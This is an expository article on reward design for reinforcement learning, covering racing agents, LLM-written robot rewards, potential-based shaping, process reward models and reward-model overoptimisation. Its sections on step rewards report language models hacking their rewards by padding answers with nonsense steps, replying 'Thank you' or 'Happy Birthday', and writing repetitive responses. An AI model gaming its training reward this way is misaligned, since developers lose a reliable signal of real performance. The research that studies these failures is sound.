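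| Timid, Soft-TAC | 0 | 2.4 |

Agents trained on the timid Soft-TAC reward collided less and tried to overtake less often than those trained on the default reward, and they finished further back. Early versions of Sophy with a heavy collision penalty behaved similarly. The experts had ranked the drives by how aggressive they looked, and the agents trained on the aggressive reward did become more aggressive. They hit more cars and left the track more often than the default agents, but they did not overtake significantly more or finish significantly higher. Contact sometimes spins a car round, and cutting a corner over grass can slow it down.

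## Experiments in which AI models write the reward

Even when a program learned the weights in a reward, people had written the terms that the weights multiplied. Since 2023, researchers have also had language models write the terms. A model can produce dozens of candidate rewards in an afternoon, but a person or a program still has to decide which of the agents trained on them behaves best.

### The automated loop

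A language model reads a description of the task and a list of the simulator's variables, then writes several reward functions as code. A program discards any code that crashes, trains an agent on each remaining reward and scores the agents. The model then receives the reward whose agent scored highest, with a summary of how training went, and writes revised versions for the next round.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares several of these systems, describes one round on a task where a simulated arm must press a button. The model wrote eight rewards. After a million steps of training on each, the best agent pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst never did. The model then revised the best reward, using a record of how the values of its terms for reaching, pressing and centring had changed during training.

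This approach comes from *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to write 16 rewards per round for five rounds. The search ran five times for each task, allowing up to 400 rewards per task. The chosen rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Without the term-by-term summaries, the average score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

A published example shows why revision is necessary. In a reward function for turning an object in a robot hand, the first draft added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the total, so the reward rose as the fingers moved away. The revised version gave more reward for smaller distances and penalised spinning the object too fast.

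Eureka picks the best reward using the benchmark's measure of success, such as whether the object reached its target, and is compared with experts on the same measure. The experts presumably knew the measure too, but they probably didn't each try 400 rewards, as Eureka did. However, the training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards.

More elaborate versions of the loop have added little. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices and found that only four clearly helped, including shortening the feedback summaries and using the version of the agent saved when its own reward peaked during training. Revision mattered less than in Eureka. On seven of ten tasks, with a budget of 16 rewards, writing them all at once worked about as well as revising them over several rounds. Revision helped on the other three, which were among the harder ones.

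### Gran Turismo without a measure of success

Good sportsmanship has no ready-made measure, as the designers of Sophy found. Ma and colleagues (2025) therefore built a loop for Gran Turismo 7 that doesn't need one. They told GPT-4o to design a reward for winning races while obeying the rules and driving in a sporting way. It saw the names and descriptions of the game's variables, but not the game's code. Each search had four rounds, with five stages in each:

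1. GPT-4o described a set of reward terms in English, then wrote the code and chose the weights. It did this ten times.
2. A filter kept the five rewards with the highest trajectory alignment coefficient, meaning those that agreed best with the preferences collected so far.
3. The system trained an agent on each of the five for a fifth of the usual time.
4. GPT-4.1, a vision-language model, compared every pair of agents. It described matching 15-second clips, using both the images and the game's numerical data, and then chose the better agent from up to three minutes of these descriptions.
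5. One of the researchers watched the winning agent and wrote feedback for GPT-4o.

After the last round, they trained agents on the final reward for the full training time and raced them against 19 of the game's built-in drivers, starting from last place. To meet the conduct thresholds, an agent had to spend no more time touching other cars, or off the course, than the worst of five agents trained on Sophy's reward. The table shows ten searches with the full system and ten with each of two variants.

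| Outcome | Full system | One reward per round, human feedback | Full system, but a model wrote the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the conduct thresholds | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Finished higher than the Sophy baseline on average | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The human feedback seems to have mattered most for behavior, since even the variant with a single reward per round usually met the thresholds. The gap between 10 and 3 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 3 and 1 in the second row easily could be.

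However, the feedback that replaced the human's was a weak substitute. The model that wrote it was told to summarise the agent's driving neutrally, without judging whether it was good or bad. A model told to criticise the driving might have given better feedback. GPT-4o's training data may also have included Sophy's reward, which was published in 2022. The experiment covered only one car on one track.

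To check GPT-4.1's choices, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked ten people who knew the game to judge pairs of agents from ten of the rounds, using only video. The model, which had both video and numerical data, agreed with people 74% of the time, and people agreed with one another 79% of the time. Its agreement with them fell to 71% when it had only the numerical data and to 63% when it had only the video. The model's judgement therefore depended heavily on exact measurements, which a simulator can supply more easily than a real robot can.

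The filter probably contributed little. It needed about 100 comparisons to predict clearly better than chance which agents the model would prefer, and each search had collected at most 30 by the start of its last round.

### Similarity to the human reward

In Gran Turismo, it would have been nearly useless to check generated rewards by their similarity to Sophy's reward, which experts had already refined. Across the generated rewards, similarity had a correlation of −0.18 with the agent's finishing place, so it accounted for about 3% of the variation in places. The agents in this comparison had trained for only a fifth of the usual time, which may have weakened the relationship.

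The generated rewards differed mostly in their weights, and the successful ones did not depend on unusual ideas about racing. All 200 covered progress, collisions and track limits, and 91% covered smooth driving. When the researchers adjusted the weights to imitate the best generated reward, the average correlation with it rose to nearly 1.

They then retrained agents on two poor rewards adjusted in this way. One improved, while the other produced higher finishing places but more collisions than expected from its near-perfect correlation.

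One possible reason is that a correlation over individual steps gives little weight to rare events. Suppose the progress reward has a standard deviation of 1 and contact occurs, independently of progress, on one step in a thousand. A reward that subtracts 5 for contact and one that subtracts 10 then have a correlation of 0.99, although the second penalizes contact twice as much.

Studies of robot tasks also found that a reward's similarity to a human-written one poorly predicts how well it works. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few correlated negatively but worked much better than the experts' did. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured similarity with a distance that ignores potential-based shaping, so two rewards that differ only in such shaping count as the same. The generated rewards were much closer to the human ones than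 random rewards were, but their distance hardly predicted the agents' scores, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another.

These results fit the earlier finding that the ranking of rewards changes with the learning algorithm and its settings. They don't show that the experts' rewards express the task badly, because a reward that closely matches theirs may still be harder for a particular agent to learn from.

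### Asking a model only for a potential

A generated reward can change which policy is optimal, just as a hand-written one can. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its generated rewards are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

A safer method keeps a trusted sparse reward and has the model write only a potential function for shaping. A wrong potential can then slow learning, but the shaping theorem guarantees that it can't change the best policy. The theorem requires that shaping and return use the same discount factor, that the code subtract the same potential when the agent leaves a state as it added when the agent entered, and that the potential be zero at the end of the episode.

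Müller and Kudenko (2026) showed small vision-language models pairs of camera images from a robot task and asked which was closer to the goal. They used the answers to train a network that gives each image a potential between 0 and 0.9. The answers were poor, with accuracy ranging from 48% to 75% over seven tasks, while always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. On the four tabletop tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, even though the test included both orders of every pair.

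Agents still learned faster on all seven tasks than with the sparse reward alone, though only slightly faster on the two where the answers were no better than chance. Adding the learned score directly to the sparse reward, instead of using it as a potential, interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in the main comparison.

In a harsher test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model's answers with ones that were always wrong. Agents learning to open a door started slowly but still learned the task, and eventually did better than agents given only the sparse reward. The researchers suggest that even misdirected shaping may have made the agents explore more.

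This construction meets the conditions, at least as defined. Whenever the network changes, the code recalculates both halves of every stored shaping reward, so all the rewards in use come from the same potential. The definition also sets the final potential to zero, although the pseudocode omits this step. If the code omitted it too, the effect at the start of a run would be small. At γ = 0.99, a potential of 0.9 remaining after 280 steps is discounted to only 0.05, while the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step at the goal.

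*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) trains a model to estimate how much of a manipulation task a robot has completed, and adds the discounted change in this estimate to a reward of 1 for finishing. In its proof, the added rewards sum to a constant that depends on the starting state. This requires the estimate to be zero at the end of every run. A progress estimate would normally be 1 for a finished task and might be 0.8 when time runs out, so the code has to replace both values with zero.

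Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, have a language model divide a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1. The score serves as the potential. Their proof treats the current subgoal as part of the state, which is sound if the code does the same. But the published algorithm calculates the shaping reward as

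$$\gamma\,\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g)$$

with the old subgoal g in both terms, even when the agent has just completed it and is about to receive a new one, g′.

If the agent picks up a key, its score for "get the key" becomes 1, so the code adds γ. At the next step, the code subtracts the score for the new subgoal, "unlock the door", which may be 0. Nothing cancels the γ, so the agent keeps a bonus for completing the subgoal. The model also sometimes revises its plan, so an agent might be able to collect such bonuses on easy subgoals instead of finishing the task. Using Φ(s′, g′) in the first term would fix this.

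Hounwanou and colleagues also checked the guarantee on a task with three states, and the best policy remained the best under all four potentials they tried. The check couldn't reveal the problem with subgoals because the subgoal never changed. They also mistakenly left a non-zero potential at the end of the run. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a value of 0.71 for the best policy, but setting the final potential to zero would give −0.1. A different potential would have exposed this error. If the final state had a potential of −3 and the others 0, finishing would be worth −1.53, which is worse than the best way of never finishing, at about −0.47.

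Their training experiment tested only the subgoals, not shaping, because asking the model for scores at every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. Agents that received subgoals succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 28% for agents without them, but with three runs of each, the difference could be chance. The more informative result is that no agent advanced past its first subgoal. The model wrote instructions such as "Turn left to face the wall", while the program that checked for completion looked for phrases such as "pick up".

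In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language agents that do household chores and school science experiments in text. For each task, a model turned one successful demonstration into a sequence of milestones with values from 0 to 1. Another model, with no special training, judged which milestone the agent had reached, and that milestone's value became the potential.

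The potentials don't cancel, because the shaping reward uses a discount factor of 0.99 while the return uses 0.9405, and because the potential at the end isn't zero. The researchers chose different discount factors to favour early progress, and say that the result is not policy-invariant. A wrong judgement of progress can therefore change which behaviour is best.

For example, suppose one agent immediately reaches a state with a potential of 0.8 but stays stuck there until the run ends after 30 steps. Another shows no measured progress until it completes the task on the 30th step. The stuck agent has a return of 0.69 and the successful one 0.34. If the discounts matched and the final potential were zero, the stuck agent's return would be 0 and the successful one's would be 0.75.

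In practice, training with these rewards raised the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points over training on the final outcome alone, in all six combinations of model and environment. Real successes usually show some progress before the last step, so a reversal this large may be rare. Zhao and colleagues didn't test matching discounts, so it is unclear whether giving up the guarantee helped. Their method also used a successful demonstration of each task, which the outcome-only training didn't.

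### Less labour, but the same need for judgement

The automated loop replaces much of an engineer's work with computing. Each Gran Turismo search trained 20 agents for a fifth of the usual time each, which adds up to four full training runs. A full run takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations. The researcher only had to write one comment per round, though the team had also worked to name and describe the game's variables clearly.

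Some systems also have the model write the measure of success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) has a language model write its own performance measures from a description of the task. In a Eureka-style comparison in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra built both the task environment and the evaluator before it wrote any rewards. If a model misunderstands the task, the same misunderstanding can enter both the reward and the measure, and a policy can then score well despite the error.

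A success measure written by people can also miss what they want. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a humanoid that was supposed to push a package gently to a target. Trained with a reward from Eureka, it threw the package there, which counted as success. Their system divides the instruction into subtasks, such as standing behind the package and staying in contact with it, and has a vision-language model score each one from video. The humanoid trained with this system pushed the package as instructed. But the reported improvement in following instructions is also based on a model's ratings of video, so it isn't independent evidence that people would agree.

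People who judge a robot from video can miss what matters. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated trained agents themselves. Their ratings of task completion correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on tabletop tasks, where success is easy to see, but at only 0.36 on tasks in which a robot assists a patient. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, even though at one point it pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

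On a set of humanoid tasks, nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned similar rewards for "walking" and "crawling". Two raters can't settle what looks natural, but few people would call either behaviour a success.

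When the researchers watched the clips themselves, they also found that their AI judge had been scoring some that didn't show whether the robot had done the task. They rendered those clips again from a better camera angle.

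## Step-by-step rewards for language models: theory and experiments

Rewarding a language model only for a correct final answer makes the reward sparse. Developers who want a denser reward can use a process reward model to score every step of a solution. The shaping theorem applies to text with little change, and it helps explain why models trained on some of these step rewards learned to write nonsense.

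### Text cannot loop, but it can pad

A language model's state includes everything written so far, so it grows with every token and never repeats. Even an agent that keeps opening and closing the same web page is always in a new state, because its state includes the record of those actions.

The model can still raise its reward by adding unnecessary steps. Suppose a process reward model gives 0.8 to each step it approves, training adds up these scores, and a correct final answer adds 5. A wrong answer with twenty approved steps then scores 16, while a right answer with five scores 9. Giving a bonus only once per milestone stops this accumulation, though *When LLM Reward Design Fails* points out that such a bonus can still change which run scores highest.

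Suppose the potential Φ is the estimated chance that the text so far will lead to a correct answer, and each step's reward is the change in Φ. If the estimate starts at 0.3 and ends at 0.9, the rewards add up to 0.6, whether there are five steps or twenty. Repeating a known fact gets no reward. A mistake that lowers the estimate by 0.4 gets a reward of −0.4, and correcting it gets +0.4.

This removes the reason to pad, but the reward still isn't neutral, because a different answer might end at 0.5 and earn only 0.2. The reward is neutral only if the potential drops to zero when the response is complete, so that the last step subtracts the 0.9. Every response to the prompt then gets −0.3 from shaping, so only the separate reward for correctness distinguishes them.

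A step reward can also be harmless without having this form. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that this depends on whether the actions that earn the highest total step reward also lead to the best outcome, which can't be determined from the score of a single step. A judge that sees only the latest message can easily rank actions incorrectly, because earlier evidence may change which action is best.

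Developers can estimate Φ for text by restarting a model many times from the same half-finished answer and counting how often it succeeds. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that this is not generally possible for robots, because nobody can reset the physical world at will.

### The theorem under a KL penalty

The original shaping proof did not cover the KL penalty, but the result still holds. For one prompt x, training maximises

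$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right]$$

To prove that the best policy has the form given earlier, call that policy π*:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

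Substituting this for r in the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy being trained. The second is zero if that policy equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

Potential-based shaping with no discounting and a final potential of zero changes each response's total reward by −Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the potential of the prompt alone. This multiplies both the numerator for every response and Z(x) by e^(−Φ(x)/β), so the factor cancels and every probability stays the same. Φ(x) may differ between prompts because probabilities are normalized only over responses to the same prompt. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a general version of this result.

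If the developer forgets to set the final potential to zero, that potential becomes part of the reward. For example, if the reference model assigns equal probability to two correct answers whose final potentials differ by 0.5, the best policy at β = 0.1 makes one about 148 times as likely as the other.

The KL penalty also makes the scale of the reward matter. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, whereas without the penalty it would leave the best policy unchanged. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this point for the closely related case in which training rewards randomness.

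### How training code breaks the guarantee

Many training systems normalise rewards by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. Subtracting the same number from every response's total doesn't affect how responses compare, but subtracting a number from every step changes the totals of longer responses more. In the neutral example above, the steps of each response sum to −0.3. If responses average ten steps, the average step earns −0.03, and subtracting that average adds 0.03 to every step. A twenty-step response then gains 0.6 and a five-step response only 0.15, so the normalised reward favours longer responses.

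When the average step reward is positive, the bias reverses. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) saw this in training in *Stop Summation*. When they subtracted the average reward per step of the other responses to the same question, the model learned to write its whole answer as a single step. That made the process reward model useless, since it had only one step to score.

Discounting causes a similar problem, because setting γ below the usual 1 favours short answers. At γ = 0.999 per token, a correct 1,000-token answer keeps 37% of its reward and a correct 5,000-token answer keeps 0.7%. If the shaping term uses a discount of 0.99 per step and the return uses none, a solution that stays at Φ = 0.8 loses 0.008 per step, or about 0.8 over a hundred steps, while a hopeless solution with Φ near zero loses almost nothing.

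Clipping can let a model gain reward by making mistakes and then gradually fixing them. Suppose the code limits each reward to between −0.5 and 0.5. A mistake that lowers Φ from 0.9 to 0.1 should give a reward of −0.8, but the model receives only −0.5. If it then raises Φ back to 0.9 in four steps of 0.2, it receives the full 0.8. The model gains 0.3 overall and can repeat the cycle.

The potential may also change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover one that changes with the policy. If a whole response is scored with one version of the potential, the terms still cancel and leave −Φ(x) for that version. But two responses to the same prompt scored with different versions get different constants, so one can look better only because of when it was scored.

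A fixed potential can also become outdated as the model changes, because an estimated chance of success depends on which model will finish the answer. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) cites evidence that shaping with a value estimate from a different policy is harmful.

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the effect of drift in a learned shaping function for chat responses. When the function used a frozen copy of the reference model to encode text, its output had a variance of 0.002 over 1,000 training steps. When it used the changing policy instead, the variance was 0.087, and the trained model's win rate on an instruction-following test fell from 90.8% to 87.1%.

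Chu also offers a proof of policy invariance, but it has a gap. Chu correctly shows that the shaping total depends only on the first and last states, then concludes that the total doesn't depend on the policy. But it does, because the last state is the finished response, which the policy wrote. Chu also trained the shaped reward to rank preferred responses above rejected ones, and a shaping total that was the same for every response couldn't help with that. With the published shaping weight of 0.3 and β of 0.004, a difference of 0.1 in final potential multiplies the probability of one response relative to another by about 1,800. The method did beat the same training algorithm without shaping, at 84.3%, but probably because it adds a second learned reward.

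### From ranking answers to training on the scores

Process reward models began as a way to check mathematics. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on the steps of solutions to word problems with feedback on their final answers. Lightman and colleagues (2023) made the same comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), their reward model trained on steps did significantly better than one trained on final answers, but required 800,000 human labels.

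Process reward models have been most useful for choosing among finished answers. A language model writes many solutions, the process reward model scores every step, and the program typically picks the solution whose worst step scores highest. Cheng and colleagues tested their process reward model on 1,024 solutions to each problem from the MATH benchmark. A single solution was right 42.4% of the time, the most common answer 57.4%, and the answer picked using the reward model 62.6%.

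Later teams replaced the human labels with automatic ones. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had a model complete each partial solution eight times and labelled the latest step correct if any completion reached the right answer. This test is generous, because a step passes 83% of the time if the model has a 20% chance of finishing correctly after it. A step that contributes nothing can also pass, because the model can still reach the right answer from there.

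Gao and colleagues then used the scores as rewards to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics questions. They made up to five passes through the data and tested the model on MATH.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct final answer only | 30.6% |
| Plus a learned score for the whole answer | 30.6% |
| Plus step scores, after one epoch | 11.2% |
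| Plus normalised step scores, after two epochs | 29.7% |
| Plus normalised step scores, after five epochs | 12.4% |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Plus step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

With plain step scores, the model learned to pad its responses with extra steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote short generic steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and then steps of one word or an emoji. The step "nothing" scored 0.13. The response had a return of 146, while a correct answer was worth 5. Scores run from 0 to 1, so even a step with a low score adds to the total, and 39 more steps at 0.13 each are worth more than a correct answer.

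Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so steps scoring above the threshold earn nothing and those below it lose reward. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The later scores cancel, so the return from any step onward is that step's score plus the reward for a correct answer. Delta subtracts in the opposite order from potential-based shaping and leaves the first step's score in the total, so it doesn't guarantee policy invariance. But a model can gain at most 1 from that score, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

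Two fixes that are more obvious worked less well. Gao and colleagues added nonsense or repeated sentences to correct solutions. The padded solution could still score higher than the original after subtracting a fixed penalty for each step or dividing the score by the number of steps.

The step scores added little to accuracy once Clip and Delta had removed the incentive to pad. Across six models, training on step scores with both methods applied changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points, compared with rewarding only the final answer. The improvement was larger, up to about 2 points, when the models sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely token.

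### Taking the lowest step score

Cheng and colleagues attribute the problem to adding up the step scores. When a program instead ranks finished solutions by their worst step, an extra step can lower a solution's score but never raise it. They used the same rule in training by giving the lowest step scores so much weight that the total is close to the minimum, and steps after the worst one get no credit.

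A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters averaged 39.5% accuracy over five benchmarks before training. When its reward was the sum of the scores for its reasoning steps, training collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the average had fallen to about 30%. The model had learned to write high-scoring steps that explained how to approach a problem, and to leave out the solution.

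With the minimum, training on the same step scores produced an average of 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a verifiable reward. On one benchmark, training with step scores also matched the accuracy of training with the verifiable reward alone in about 30% as many training steps.

Using the minimum step score only delayed the reward hacking. Around training step 270, the model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for a step can't reflect whether anything follows. Using the minimum probably also strengthens the incentive to give very short answers, since each additional step could lower the minimum.

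Adding a verifiable reward on a tenth of the problems largely prevented this and gave the best average, 53.3%. Most of the improvement over the verifiable reward alone came from one benchmark of 40 problems, where accuracy was 82.5% with the mixture and 60% with either reward alone. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture averaged 46.0% and the verifiable reward 45.3%. The mixture also beat the verifiable reward by 3.8 and 2.7 points on two other models, so it probably has some benefit, but less than the 53.3% average suggests.

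Another approach gives a wrong answer credit only for the part before its first mistake. *Cliff* (2026) works out how large this credit can safely be. Suppose a correct answer takes 300 tokens and earns 1 per token, while a wrong one contains 1,000 valid tokens before its mistake. If valid tokens in wrong answers earn 0.5 each, the wrong answer scores 500 and the correct one 300. With lengths in this ratio, the credit must stay below 0.3 per token for the correct answer to score higher. It must be much lower still to ensure that a wrong answer never gains by getting longer, and the main experiments in *Cliff* gave no credit at all.

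### DeepSeek's case for rewarding only the outcome

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1 but decided against training with them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a single step in general reasoning is hard to define, and that its correctness is hard to judge because labels from models may be poor and labeling by people doesn't scale. DeepSeek also considered reward hacking inevitable with a learned process reward, and retraining the reward model takes computing power and complicates the training system. The company found these models good at ranking finished answers, and it cautions that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

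DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for a correct final answer and the required format. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is strong evidence that step rewards aren't necessary for teaching long reasoning, although DeepSeek gives no figures for its own attempts to use them.

The result depended on a capable starting model. The algorithm compares 16 responses to each question, so if all 16 are wrong, the comparison provides no signal about correctness. A model that solves a question 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. For a model that solves it once in a thousand attempts, the chance is 1.6%. DeepSeek's early trials with smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful improvement on AIME.

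Checking only the final answer also misses some bad behaviour. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which combined a verifiable reward with doubled step scores, the model began to produce long, highly repetitive responses that happened to end in the right answer. The checker accepted them, the process reward model did not penalise them, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Rewards for each turn of an agent

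An agent that uses tools works in turns. It sends a search query or a database command, reads the result and decides what to do next. A task can take dozens of turns, and a reward at the end indicates little about which ones mattered.

The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes three methods for rewarding individual turns. One has a language model judge each turn, another trains a value estimator on information the agent can't see, and the third derives turn rewards from final outcomes. The third method was competitive with separately trained estimators and needed much less computation.

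Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained search agents on questions with known answers. After each turn, a frozen copy of the original model estimates how likely the right answer is, given everything the agent has found so far. Let d be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, which shrinks as the answer becomes easier to predict. Leaving out a small constant, the reward for turn k + 1 is

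$$\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Halving d earns 0.69, whether d falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.2 to 0.1, while a fall from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02. The rewards for a whole run sum to log(d₀/d_T), where T is the number of turns, so a search that leaves d unchanged adds nothing. Because this sum depends on the final value of d, it is an extra reward for gathering evidence, not neutral shaping. Training also keeps the reward for a correct final answer.

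The version that Tao and colleagues used loses some of this protection. A search may return only a link, and the evidence appears when the agent opens it on the next turn. They therefore gave each turn a weighted average of its own reward and those of the next few turns. With two turns weighted equally, a useless search just before a decisive one gets half of the decisive search's reward.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, training with turn rewards raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 7.2% to 35.6% and that of a 30-billion-parameter model from 8.4% to 42.6%. These gains are measured against the models before this training, so they include any improvement that reinforcement learning would have produced without turn rewards.

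Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, isolated the effect of the reward more carefully. Their agent handled customer requests for a simulated shop, and a program checked the shop's database at the end. In each experimental run, they collected one batch of attempts and trained separate copies of the agent on it with different rewards. The table gives the average partial-credit score on new tasks after a single update.

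| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.522 |
| 1 or 0 for the final result | 0.484 |
| Partial credit for the final result, given to every turn | 0.563 |
| The same, rounded to three levels | 0.560 |
| Partial credit, given to the turns that made measurable progress | 0.510 |
| Partial credit, given to random turns | 0.513 |

The three-level reward did nearly as well as the finer one. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to batches in which every attempt failed. In those batches, a reward of 1 or 0 gives the algorithm nothing to compare, while partial credit still gives it differences between attempts. The most effective reward in this experiment had more possible values than a 1-or-0 reward but was not given more often.

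Rewarding the turns that made progress was no better than rewarding random ones. In 98% of attempts, all measurable progress came on a single turn, when the agent changed the database. But success took five to eight tool calls, so giving all the credit to that turn left the other necessary calls, such as looking up the customer and the order, unrewarded. In a separate toy simulation, concentrating credit helped only when the program could check about 80% of the necessary steps individually.

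The comparison covers only the first update, because after that each copy would have collected different data. An outcome reward that looks harmful after one update may work well in a long run, such as R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. The drop from 0.522 to 0.484 is also weak evidence of harm, since one of the five runs improved. The disadvantage of concentrating credit is better established, because it reappeared on a second benchmark and in 32 runs with another model.

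### Which tasks favour which reward

The strongest results for outcome-only rewards are in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and a large model already succeeds some of the time. In the mathematics experiments above, dense rewards mainly sped up training and usually had a modest effect on final accuracy.

The case for dense rewards is stronger when success is rare. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a simulated task in which an agent rewarded only for the final answer needed more than 12 million attempts to succeed once. It proposes extracting intermediate points from a known solution and rewarding the model for matching them, so the method works only on problems that someone has already solved.

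Step rewards have also helped real agents. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) cites experiments in which agents that operated computer interfaces, played text games or wrote code consistently did better with step scores added to the outcome reward than with the outcome reward alone. Milestone-based potentials also helped in the household and science tasks described earlier. In both cases the agents still had the outcome reward, so these results support adding step rewards to it, not replacing it. *RSPO* (2026) warns that step and outcome rewards can still conflict.

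Dense rewards aren't always better for long tasks, however. In *VETTA* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, using a method that estimates the value of each turn and each token. It solved 84.9% of puzzles when trained with sparse rewards and 80.7% with dense ones. Dense rewards may be less useful when the training method learns good value estimates.

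The best choice of reward also seems to depend on the size of the model. *The Horizon Gap* reports that, among agents that use tools, smaller models benefited from rewards introduced in stages and from extra exploration, while larger ones learned faster with a simpler dense reward. Many of the experiments on step rewards used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to models as large as the 671-billion-parameter one that DeepSeek trained on outcomes alone.

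## Learned reward models and combined rewards in language models

When no program can check a language model's answers, developers train the model on scores from a reward model. They often combine these scores with other signals, using hand-chosen weights, much as engineers do for robots.

### Fitting a score to people's choices

The formula introduced earlier for turning two scores into a preference, $P(A \succ B) = 1/(1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$, is called the **Bradley–Terry model** and dates from 1952. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each comparison, it lowers the loss −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the recorded choice.

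If judges prefer A to B in three comparisons out of four, the loss is lowest at P = 0.75, which puts A ahead by log 3, or about 1.1 points. If they prefer A in all four, a larger lead always lowers the loss, so the gap keeps widening until training stops. The size of a gap can therefore reflect how long training lasted as well as how strongly the judges felt.

Nobody can read a reward model term by term, but the driving audit's check on preference order still works because it needs only the scores. An engineer can write two answers that everyone would rank the same way and see whether the model scores the better one higher, though this tests the model only on answers the engineer thought of.

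A formula for metres gained measures distance correctly wherever the car goes, even if distance is the wrong thing to reward. A reward model is trained on a sample of responses, and its errors tend to grow as responses become less like that sample. Training the policy makes this worse because it favours responses that score highly, including those the reward model has overrated.

A racing simulator records the lap time after every run, so engineers can easily compare the reward with the result. With language models, people have to judge whether a reply helped the user, and it takes a great many judgements to find the point at which further training starts to do harm.

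### How far a reward model can be trusted

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human labels in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model instead of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to measure the true quality of the responses.

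They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n responses and a program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, an effect called **overoptimisation**. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, the gold scores followed

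$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the reward model. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. At one and a half times the peak distance, three quarters of the gain remains. Under the second formula, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Stopping slightly late therefore loses little of the gain, but a long run can lose all of it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

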